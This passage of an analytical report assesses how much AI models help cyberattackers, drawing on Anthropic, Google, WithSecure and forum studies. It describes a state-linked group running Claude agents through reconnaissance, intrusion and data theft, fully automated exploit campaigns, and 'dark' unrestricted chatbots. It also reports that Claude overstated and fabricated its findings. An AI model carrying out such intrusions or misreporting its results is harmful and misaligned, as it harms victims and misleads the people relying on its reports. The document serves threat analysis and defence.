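Lasting tools may also matter less than they used to. If an agent can write new code for each target, the attacker doesn't need to maintain the old code. The attacker does need lasting access to a good agent, and OALABS's attacker had some in reserve, since his files included several other stolen Claude installations. This arrangement suits someone who will take any victim, but it is less useful to a group that must stay hidden in one chosen network for months, or to a criminal business whose customers expect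 its software to work every day. Such groups need people or agents that can maintain a system and explain why it broke, and the mail platform's long run of faults suggests that models could only partly do this.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic takes the stronger view that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, because AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. The report's examples include a political activist and separate criminals who each kept up campaigns against several victims. In one criminal case, attackers who had broken into a software provider collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

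These results are much bigger than anything Talos's beginners achieved. But Anthropic describes the criminals in these cases as advanced actors whose existing activity AI had boosted, which fits Talos's finding at least as well as it fits the claim about unsophisticated attackers. Gaps in labour and tools are also the easiest for a model to close, whereas the denial-of-service operator was still stuck despite having a tool and nearly 2,000 devices.

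### Which attackers leave logs

Nick Biasini of Talos explains in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers in Talos's study had exposed the files online by accident, so careful attackers are missing. If carelessness goes with low skill, the logs contain too many beginners and may not include the best experts. Talos may then have understated the gap between beginners and experts. It may also have overstated the gap, if the most capable groups depend on private knowledge of their targets that a model adds little to.

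Experienced and successful attackers can be careless too. One operator in Anthropic's report used ten cloud machines to search 1.8 million phone apps for passwords and keys left in their code, but exposed one of the machines and several access tokens. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes ransomware affiliates who had a human approve the agents' work and targeted an estimated 62 organisations, yet left their own infrastructure open. The server in SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) was also open to outsiders, although the agents on it had stolen 737,793 payment cards.

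flyingpenguin argues that an attacker who runs a model locally leaves nothing behind. That is too strong. No AI company would have a record of such use, but OALABS did not rely on company records. It read files that the agent software had saved on the server, and an agent connected to a private model can save similar files. The bigger gap may be people who type questions into an ordinary chatbot in a web browser, since their conversations stay mostly with the provider.

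Successful attacks are probably overrepresented in the logs as well. OALABS received its files because the attacker had broken into someone's server, and a beginner whose agent never breaks in leaves no files on a victim's machine. Researchers then choose what to publish. Talos picked its examples to cover a range of uses, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable it has found rather than as typical misuse. The logs show that a person with little skill can breach companies with an agent, but the share of such people who try and succeed is unknown and could be far lower than these cases suggest.

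## State-backed groups and their use of models, 2025 to 2026

Most of the attackers in the recovered logs lacked at least one skill that their plans required, which gave them an obvious reason to use a model. State-backed groups usually have specialists already, but a model could save those specialists time and let them attack more targets. It could also fill gaps in a group's skills, since a group with excellent intruders may have nobody who writes phone apps or speaks the victim's language. Such gaps are probably common, given Smeets's doubts about most military cyber commands.

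### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, including at major technology companies and government agencies, but gave no exact number.

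The group had built a system that gave parts of an attack to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results, sometimes over several days. People stepped in at a few points:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Set the general direction |
| Getting in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested attack code | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
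| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It bases this on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but does not define a unit of work. In one worked example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. If the longer jobs also got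 the longer reviews, people accounted for about 3 to 5 percent of the time in these examples, so the 10 to 20 percent presumably includes other work, such as choosing targets.

The estimate may leave out a lot of human work. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it would have missed anything the operators did by hand or with another model. It is also unclear whether the figure counts the work of building the system before the campaign.

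Even an accurate figure for the share of the work would be a poor measure of the share of expertise. The people in this campaign decided which organisations to attack, whether a flaw justified an attempt, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that there were perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. These closely resemble the decisions that Smeets assigns to targeteers and strategists, and ten minutes spent on one may require more expertise than four hours of scanning.

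Anthropic does not explain why the group kept these decisions for people. The operators may have distrusted Claude's judgement, but a government may also want a person to be responsible for breaking into another government's systems, however good the model is. The group's choice is therefore only weak evidence about whether Claude could have made the decisions itself.

The obvious gain for a group like this is saved labour. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the tactical work, the same staff could in principle handle five to ten times as much. The gain for the whole operation would be smaller, because a state campaign also needs the linguists, lawyers and country analysts on Smeets's list. Claude did do some of the analysts' work, however, by sorting the stolen data.

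GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools, and its own programming went mainly into connecting Claude to them. Anthropic infers that less experienced groups could now potentially run attacks of this kind, and some of the 2026 cases suggest it may be right. But Anthropic also describes GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, so this campaign is evidence of AI amplifying existing expertise rather than replacing it. Nobody outside the group knows how many of the 30 targets it would have breached using the same tools and ordinary scripts, without Claude.

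The extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, probably more than GTG-1002 breached. Anthropic still considers GTG-1002's espionage campaign an escalation because people intervened much less often. The two totals are hard to compare because an extortionist can move on to any organisation with money and weak defences, while a spy usually needs to breach a particular one. Reducing the labour each attack takes therefore probably helps the extortionist more.

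### When the model misjudged its own results

Anthropic reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. In its shorter summary, Anthropic mentions only occasional errors.

These were failures of capability assessment. A group often needs a working password to reach the next system, so a group that believes in a false one overestimates what it can reach. A group that mistakes public information for a secret overestimates what its attack has achieved, and may stop too early or keep working on a worthless target. An operator can test a password in seconds, although a failed login may alert the defenders, but only somebody who knows the subject can recognise that a "secret" is already public.

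The operators also relied on findings and recommendations written by Claude when deciding whether to approve an attack. Anthropic says the errors forced the group to validate all of Claude's claims carefully, which is hard to reconcile with a review of two to ten minutes. The operators may have checked only the most important claims, or had colleagues check them elsewhere. Some false claims may also have gone unnoticed.

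Anthropic does not give an error rate for Claude's reports. If they were as unreliable as those in Yu and colleagues' test, where only about half of the claimed successes were real, the operators would have learned little from them about whether an attack had worked. A state group can at least ask a specialist to check a doubtful claim, which the beginner who breached 14 companies could not do. So an expert group probably spent some of the time the model saved on checking false findings.

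### What outsiders could check

Outside researchers objected that the report lacked technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or digital fingerprints of their files. Security companies usually publish these so that others can check their own networks for the same attackers. Without them, outsiders could not test the attribution to China or match the campaign to a group they already knew.

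I think that is a fair objection to the attribution and the claimed intrusions, but the missing details would have helped less in checking the 80 to 90 percent estimate. That requires Anthropic's records of what the group asked Claude to do. File fingerprints might not have identified the attackers either, since they mostly used tools anyone can download.

Anthropic says that it notified the affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners, so some outsiders may have seen more. Its published correction was about Claude's speed. The shorter summary first gave a peak of thousands of requests per second, which was hundreds of times too high. A day later Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected speed is too fast for a person at a keyboard, which is good evidence that software was directing Claude, but it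 doesn't show how good Claude's decisions were.

### Google's reports, from productivity to autonomy

Google has a broader view than Anthropic because it sees misuse of its own Gemini models, tracks hacking groups, and investigates break-ins for victims through its subsidiary Mandiant. In January 2025 it concluded that models were making state groups more productive, but that the groups had not yet used them to develop new capabilities. Google published five more reports by November 2026, and its judgement changed during that period.

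Google's assessment first changed in November 2025, when it wrote that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains". It changed because of malware that used a model while running, either to write some of its instructions, which are normally written in advance, or to disguise its code so that security software would miss it. Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking hackers, called this a significant step but "still nascent". State-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China were meanwhile trying to use models for familiar work, such as reconnaissance, deceptive emails and stealing data.

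Malware that queries a model is a new technique, but it does not necessarily make a group more capable, since the group may still be able to break into only the same kinds of target as before. Google's findings from 2025 are much better evidence of new techniques than of new targets.

Google's February 2026 report added little about new capabilities. It described groups using models to speed up reconnaissance and to write messages that win a target's trust before the attack. Attackers were only beginning to show interest in agents that could help develop malware. One new malware family used Gemini experimentally to generate code for the next stage of an attack.

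By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift to "industrial-scale application" of models. Google had also found the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI (*Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*). This is stronger evidence of capability improvement, because a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so it can work even on fully updated systems. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented that. However, the attacker was a criminal, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. State groups from China, North Korea and Russia were using AI to research software flaws, which is an earlier step in developing an exploit.

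The most informative state case in May was APT45, a North Korean group. According to clawdbytes (2026), it sent models thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attack code worked, which Google considered impractical without AI. This looks like amplification, since people who know how to exploit a flaw are working through many more of them. But enough amplification can also make new goals achievable. For example, a team might be able to study only ten flaws a month by hand, when one in a thousand would open the network it wants. With a model that lets it study thousands, the team may get in without learning anything new. The number of prompts measures only effort, though, and nobody outside the group knows how many working attacks resulted.

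Google Threat Intelligence Group's next report, published in September, described an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks, according to SecurityBrief Asia. In the most striking case, an attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems, then used agents to plan, build and launch a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. This attacker, too, was after money, according to CyberInsider. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said one could also assume that their operations had benefited. That is plausible, but it is an assumption and does not show how much AI helped them.

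*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes both criminals and state groups using AI to automate and scale their attacks. "Reach" is accurate if it means the number of targets. The firewall attacker reached many targets but still gave up on well-defended networks.

### An attack without a person in the loop

Russian-speaking hackers carried out what Google's analysts believe was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The claim, Google's strongest so far, appears in the November 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The hackers' system used newly published software fixes to build attacks on the flaws being fixed, and launched those attacks without waiting for approval. Data on one of the attackers'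 servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Google did not link the hackers to a state or a known group.

A year earlier, Anthropic had called false findings an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The new system may have overcome this partly because, like the firewall attacker, it could try an attack on many targets and see what worked. On 21 October, software makers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Attack code had evidently become much easier to produce than working attack code, but an automated system can find the code that works by testing it.

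Trial and error makes an attack easier to detect, and Google found that the automated tools left many traces. Detection matters more to a spy who needs to stay inside one ministry's network for a year than to a criminal who wants any vulnerable website. That may be one reason why the clearest case of full automation does not come from a known state group.

It is also unclear how little people were involved. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's analysts put the current threat at "Stage 5", where models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This may describe the threat in general, and the Russian-speaking hackers may be ahead of it. Somebody still set up their system, since one of its files had instructions for the user on where to enter access keys. Hultquist says such attacks use no "groundbreaking methods" but exploit unfixed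 problems much faster and on a much larger scale.

Otto also reports that Google counted 22 zero-day flaws under attack in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. A rise would be expected if models were helping attackers find flaws, but the count does not separate flaws found with AI from the rest. August may also have been an unusual month, and defenders may have become better at noticing such attacks.

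The November report describes less dramatic uses of AI by state groups. Chinese and North Korean hackers were using it to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*. A group with links to China was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. Google also saw attackers using ready-made, open-source agent systems against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia.

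One of those systems, Cairn, also features in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), a separate investigation by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The targets it describes would interest an intelligence service. Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that the attackers spoke Chinese and gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations. Their success rate was therefore at most 53 percent, far above GTG-1002's handful out of 30. Better models could explain the difference, but so could weaker targets or a looser definition of success. The attackers' use of Chinese does not establish that they worked for a government.

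These attackers could download the kind of system that GTG-1002 had to build for itself a year earlier, in 2025. If Anthropic was right that the custom part of the earlier campaign lay mostly in connecting existing tools, free software now supplies some of the engineering that set GTG-1002 apart. This is the best support for Anthropic's prediction that such attacks would spread to less experienced groups. It also means that some of the capability attackers seem to gain from the model comes from the people who wrote the free software.

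In the 2026 reports, the cases that most changed Google's assessment came from criminals or from attackers with no known link to a state. Criminals may be adopting automation faster because they can tolerate noise and failure. Google may also see less of what state groups do, since they can afford to run open-weight models on their own machines and, as RAND's experts pointed out, the most advanced state attacks seldom become public. The reports are therefore poor evidence that states are behind criminals in adopting automation.

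### GREYVIBE, a less skilled group with state aims

A weaker group offers a better test of whether AI can substitute for expertise. In May 2026 the Finnish security company WithSecure described GREYVIBE, a Russian-speaking group that had been attacking Ukrainian military, government, business and civilian targets since at least August 2025. The group sent deceptive emails in at least six campaigns and set up fake websites, including some for adult clubs, to install spyware that collected files, private messages, contacts and locations from computers and phones. Confirmed victims included Ukrainian combatants, many of them in Kharkiv.

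WithSecure has high confidence that these activities align with Russian state interests, but it does not know how the group is related to the Russian state. Its members may work for the state, take assignments from it, or belong to a mixed team. WithSecure has moderate confidence that the group has ties to the wider cybercrime world. The group also installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a small number of victims' machines, which is an unusual risk for an espionage group to take.

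The group used ChatGPT, Gemini and an image generator for nearly every part of its work, including creating fake websites and their pictures, writing malware, setting up servers, and producing the scripts that operators ran after getting into a machine. WithSecure thinks a model probably helped to build all the parts of LegionRelay, a program for controlling victims' computers. Design flaws in LegionRelay exposed some of its server's functions, which let WithSecure watch the group's activity over an extended period.

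An experienced developer might have caught those flaws. It is easy to test whether a program controls a computer, but a less skilled user may not think to check whether it also lets outsiders watch. The beginner who breached 14 companies did not think to check this either.

Still, GREYVIBE did more than Talos's beginners. It kept its campaigns going for months, rebuilt some of its malware and replaced the tools that disguised its code. The beginners had struggled to improve their capabilities over a long period. If a model supplied much of the skill GREYVIBE needed to do so, it substituted for the group's own expertise.

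The group's initial skill is harder to establish. WithSecure rates it as low-to-moderately sophisticated, partly because it relies heavily on models. This is weak evidence of limited skill, since skilled developers also use models heavily. The group's repeated security failures are better evidence. However, an early version of one of its main programs also turned up in seemingly unrelated criminal operations. WithSecure could not determine who wrote it, but GREYVIBE evidently had access to malware, and perhaps people, from outside the group.

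When it announced the research, WithSecure claimed that actors who previously lacked the skills for this kind of operation can now run it. Its analysis is more cautious, suggesting that GREYVIBE may have used AI for several purposes, including closing skill gaps, working faster, and avoiding the reuse of old code that could link it to earlier attacks. Even a very skilled group would want to avoid such links. WithSecure withheld sensitive details about the victims and what the group did to them, so outsiders cannot compare GREYVIBE's results with those of a similar group working without AI.

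### Amplification with some substitution

Models probably both amplify the existing skills of state-backed and state-aligned groups and substitute for skills they lack, but the evidence for amplification is stronger. GTG-1002 and APT45 used models to do far more work of a kind they apparently already understood. GREYVIBE provides the best evidence of substitution, mainly in building tools, but the group's starting skills are uncertain.

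Substitution may also be common inside expert groups, where outsiders can't see it. A North Korean hacker who writes poor English can now use a model to pose as a recruiter without a colleague's help. The model substitutes for a skill the hacker lacks, but if the group already had a good English speaker, its gain is that this person is free for other work.

There is much less evidence that models have replaced the people who judge what a group can achieve. In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, using reports from a model that often overstated its results. The automated attack on French websites needed less judgement because the software could try exploits and check the results. A state group that has one important target and strongly wants to stay hidden has less freedom to do that, so it probably still needs people who can judge which plans are likely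 to work.

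## What 832 banned accounts show about skill and risk

The published cases described so far are a poor guide to what is common. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study from Anthropic, covers many more people, examining 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score, which was only weakly related to the user's skill. Anthropic infers that unskilled attackers now use models to do work that used to take expertise. That may well be true, but the study is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

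### How Anthropic chose the accounts

Automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts. The 832 are only some of the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking that year, chosen because their records had enough detail to analyse. The sample therefore probably leaves out someone banned after two crude requests.

The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the attack methods from the summary, and matched them to ATT&CK, a catalogue that divides attacks into tactics, such as moving to other machines, and techniques, which are ways of carrying out a tactic. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. Accounts averaged about 17 observations each, and the median account had 16 different techniques, so an observation seems to be one technique recorded once for one account, however often the user asked for it. The counts measure how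 varied a user's requests were, but not how much work Claude did.

### What the users wanted

Most users wanted help with preparation, especially with building tools and hiding them:

| Purpose | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84% |
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 56% |
| Weakening security software | 55% |
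| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% |

ATT&CK has a category for developing capabilities, which is close to capability improvement, and 69 percent of the accounts fell into it. It has no equivalent category for capability assessment, so the study can't show how many people asked whether their tool would work. Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue also has no entry for deciding mid-attack what to do next, or for an agent that chooses its own targets.

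Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a breached network. More users may have got into one, since some may have moved through it by hand or with ordinary tools. A ban also ends an account's record, so a user whom Anthropic caught writing malware had no chance to ask for help with the later stages.

### How the risk score works

The score runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clearly the user intends harm, how skilled they are, what other intelligence reveals about them, and what they do to avoid detection.
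- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how much the model can help with the request and how risky the interface is. Agents and direct programming access score highest, because they can automate the work.
- Impact (up to 30 points) combines ratings from Anthropic's automated safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or potential harm.

"Vulnerability" here describes the model, though the word usually means a weakness in the victim's defences. None of the three parts directly measures how well the target is defended.

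The traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact because an attack needs all three to succeed, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, because they want to find accounts that deserve attention even when one part is missing or unknown. Their example is a beginner who accidentally produces a working cyberweapon while experimenting with an agent. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the beginner has no harmful intent, even though the weapon exists.

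Two invented accounts show how the choice of rule changes the ranking. To multiply, I have turned each part into a fraction of its maximum, multiplied the three fractions and put the result on a scale of 100:

| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working malware, no known victim | 28 of 35 | 28 of 35 | 0 of 30 | 56 | 0 |
| Clumsy attack on a small firm | 14 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 15 of 30 | 43 | 8 |

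Adding the component scores ranks the malware writer above the clumsy attacker, and multiplying them reverses the order. Addition makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate, because it would rather find malware before anyone uses it. It makes less sense for forecasting damage, because an account can reach 70 points with no impact. Guru and colleagues say that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The scores also do not measure uplift, because the study has no comparison group.

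### A score of 100 with an ordinary number of techniques

GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025, was the most dangerous attacker Anthropic had seen and got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, from 13 of the 14 tactics. But dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques, so ranking attackers by number of techniques would have missed it. Guru and colleagues think the group stood out because of the system it had built to run Claude with little human input.

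This is a good argument against counting an attacker's techniques, but it does not show that skill has stopped mattering. The highest-risk attacker scored 100, which requires full marks in every part of the score, and technical skill counts toward the first part. That attacker was therefore also highly skilled by Anthropic's own measure.

The researchers also recalculated the scores without skill, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. Across all 832 accounts, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The top accounts therefore didn't rank highest because of their skill grades, though they may still belong to experts. The rankings were bound to be similar because the two versions of the score share most of their points.

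### Why the scores rose

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second half.

Nearly all of these accounts were rated medium. The telecoms company Verizon analysed 793 accounts from the first 11 months of the same data for its yearly study of data breaches, the *2026 DBIR* (2026). Less than 1 percent of them, or at most seven accounts, were rated high or critical.

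A modest rise in scores can move many accounts across the line between low and medium. That line is probably near the year's average score of 46.8, since roughly half of the accounts were on each side. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure, as the study does not give the real one), an increase of about 6 points in the average would be enough to raise the share of accounts above the line from 33.5 to 56.1 percent.

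The users' requests changed less than the share of medium-risk accounts did. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves of the year. Looking up accounts inside a breached network became 8.9 percent more common, and automated data theft became 6.2 percent more common. Tool development fell by 12 percent, and phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get in, fell by 8.6 percent. Guru and colleagues call this a "subtle directional shift" and say the concentration on early stages was stable throughout the year.

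The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic may have started catching serious attackers it would previously have missed. Its classifiers also feed into the impact part of the score, so the same behaviour could score higher if a classifier became more sensitive. Better models could also raise scores, because the vulnerability part measures how much the model can help. That would be a real increase in danger, but it could happen even if the attackers and their requests stayed the same.

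A move from chatbots to agents probably explains little of the accounts' risk. Accounts that used only chat, only direct programming access or only agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This is a little surprising, since the risk score gives extra points for using agents. But about 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, leaving only about 166 that didn't, so the study could easily have missed a small difference.

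### What a correlation of 0.28 means

Claude graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. It considered the expertise the work required, how well the user operated, whether the tools were custom-made, and how deep the capabilities went. The full risk score included skill, so the researchers removed that component before comparing the score with the grade. The correlation between the skill grade and the remaining risk score was r = 0.28.

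A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation of 0.28 gives about 0.08, so differences in graded skill account for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. If both measures follow bell curves, the more skilled of two randomly chosen users will have the higher remaining score about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if skill were irrelevant. Graded skill therefore helps only a little in finding the accounts that Anthropic considers risky.

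The true relationship may be stronger, because errors in the skill grades would weaken the measured correlation. If half of the variation in the grades were random error, the correlation with actual skill would be about 0.4. Large errors are plausible because, when an agent does the work, the tools it uses reflect the model's skill as well as the user's. An expert can also look like a beginner, as Talos's mail operator might have.

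The choice of accounts probably weakens the correlation too. Anthropic is likely to notice users who seem either skilled or harmful and overlook those who are neither, so the unskilled users in the study are probably more dangerous than unskilled users in general. Some of the most skilled users are probably missing too. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary from a law firm, notes that more sophisticated attackers may avoid Anthropic's models to escape monitoring. If those attackers are also the most dangerous, the study understates how closely skill and risk are related.

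The 0.28 figure might instead be too high, because the skill grades and the rest of the score both draw on the same account activity. A user who asked for something complicated may have got high marks for both. I would still guess that the figure is too low, but the study gives no way to check.

### Similar numbers of techniques

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, adds that the least skilled users had about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes the small gap as a sign that AI can do highly technical work for a user. Guru and colleagues say 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation five years ago, but they have no earlier data for comparison.

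Counting techniques gives an easy one the same weight as a hard one. The count can also grow quickly, because one piece of malware that disguises itself, disables security software and collects files uses at least three techniques. A beginner who asks for such a program and an expert who spends a month improving one could end up with the same count.

Most of the techniques were also familiar. Verizon checked how many known malicious programs and hacking tools already used each technique, and the median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. For most of these techniques, attackers without a model already had plenty of tools to choose from, though a model can still substitute for the attacker's own expertise if they don't know how to use those tools.

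### Whether models do skilled work for the unskilled

Anthropic's best evidence comes from work inside breached networks, which the company says used to require technical knowledge. This work was the clearest sign of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a network had an average risk score of 56.4, nearly 10 points above the mean. Guru and colleagues also report that more low- and mid-skilled users asked for help with live operations in the second half of the year.

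The study does not report how many of those 54 accounts belonged to beginners. Even if all of them did, they would make up only 6.5 percent of the 832 banned accounts. The study also does not report how often users got what they asked for, or whether the results worked. Anthropic writes in its summary that AI "can now be made to perform these activities" for less sophisticated attackers, and the beginner who breached 14 companies is an example.

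Cisco Talos reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Both findings could be right because the two companies measured different things. Anthropic scored what people asked for and how much harm it might do, while Talos looked mainly at what people ended up with. A beginner and an expert who both request a password-stealing program may get similar risk scores, even if the beginner's program breaks within a week and the expert's runs for a year. Talos's measure is more relevant to whether a model can replace a group's own experts, but Talos studied far fewer people.

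The study ended in March 2026, and newer models may make up for more of a hacker's missing skill. However, Anthropic says that none of the hacking cases in its September 2026 report, which covers activity up to August, involved its stronger Fable or Mythos models.

Verizon reports that phishing made up 44 percent of the techniques for getting into a network that users sought help with. But phishing accounted for 16 percent of breaches, the same as the year before, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Verizon suggests that AI may improve a weak group's English without making its messages more successful. The comparison is rough because the number of attacks can rise while phishing's share of breaches stays the same, and because Verizon's breach data ends in November 2025.

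The figures for software flaws look more worrying. Exploiting them made up 32 percent of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in, and their share of breaches rose from 20 to 31 percent in a year, as Mishcon de Reya notes. AI may have contributed to the rise, but defenders were also falling behind. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of critical flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent, and the median organisation had 50 percent more of them to fix. Attackers would therefore have had more ways in even with the same tools and skills.

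## What criminals say about AI on underground forums

Anthropic's records cover people it caught misusing its own models, but criminals also discuss AI on forums where they trade tools and advice and argue about what works. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied these discussions from 1 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to 10 December 2025. It found that AI had changed the technical side of cybercrime very little. Coding assistants helped mainly people who could already program, while beginners got more out of ready-made scripts.

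The researchers searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for words related to AI and found 97,895 threads from the period. They then used topic modelling software to sort the threads by subject, and 11 of the 122 resulting topics were about AI. In a test on forum boards devoted to AI, the software failed to place 44 percent of the threads in any topic, so its results are better for seeing which subjects rose and fell than for judging how common each one was.

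The main findings come from close reading of 3,203 threads. Of these, 600 were a random sample, and a language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours browsing the archived forums to get a sense of the culture. The threads the model picked were longer and more detailed, but alone they would have been "wholly misleading" because they made AI-assisted coding look far more common than it was.

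### An economy of small start-ups

Hughes and colleagues treat cybercrime as an ecosystem of small technology start-ups. Like legitimate start-ups, criminal businesses mostly adapt technology that others invented and compete by finding a way to make money from it. But they have no outside investors and no legal protection, and the police may shut them down. Most experiments fail, and the successful ones spread slowly.

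Lack of skill is only one reason a criminal business can get stuck. Defenders may also block it, or too many people may be running the same scheme. A model that supplies skill helps little when the obstacle is something else. Hughes and colleagues think it usually is, because criminals can already buy or copy most of the code they need. The harder part is dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money.

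Cybercriminals learn from each other, which criminologists call social learning. Beginners start by running tools they don't understand, and pick up skills, contacts and values from more experienced members. Whether members adopt a new tool depends partly on how well it works and partly on how well it fits what the community respects. Hackers admire technical mastery, so a tool that seems to make mastery unnecessary gets a mixed reception.

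The study's title names two scenarios, one with the most disruption and one with the least. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a science fiction series, AI agents let one person run an operation that now takes a gang or a chain of paid services. In "Vibercrime", skilled criminals work somewhat faster and more beginners get started, but the business models stay the same. The name comes from "vibe coding", or having a model write software from plain-language requests while paying little attention to the code.

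Hughes and colleagues found milder elements of both. The evidence on skill fell short of even the minimum, because vibercrime assumes that models make it easier for beginners to get started, and the forums showed little sign of this.

### Where AI was useful

Forum members used AI mostly for spam, small-scale fraud and harassment. They filled websites with generated text to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, and produced messages and pictures for romance scams. One seller offered fake nude images of real women for a dollar each. Many of the money-making schemes earn very little per page or victim, so their operators had automated them long before ChatGPT. They could easily add generated text, which also helped them disguise automated activity as human.

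Even these schemes took a lot of human editing and management. AI also hurt some of them. Website operators complained that people were asking chatbots instead of searching the web, and some romance scammers thought they were losing potential victims to chatbots.

In programming, models mostly replaced web searches for error messages and standard solutions. The success stories came largely from members' legitimate jobs and hobbies. People who did use models for malware reported the same general help with coding, and Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of a model finding a new software flaw or meaningfully improving an attack. One member warned that users "need to have a basic level of how code works", or they won't know which part has broken. (The researchers altered the wording of all quotations to protect the people who wrote them.)

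This is a limited kind of amplification because it applies more to ordinary programming than to hacking. It also suggests why beginners preferred ready-made scripts. Other people have already tested the scripts that circulate on a forum, but a beginner has to test a model's new script alone.

### "Dark" chatbots and safeguards

Sellers advertise "dark" chatbots as AI without safeguards, often claiming that they were trained on hacking material. The best known is WormGPT. Many forum members asked for free access to these chatbots, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with them. The apparent developers of one widely reported service eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and ran on a model that anyone could download. Discussion of dark chatbots has declined since early 2024. Hughes and colleagues note that an earlier study of 160 forum threads,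 by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, also found very little successful use of them.

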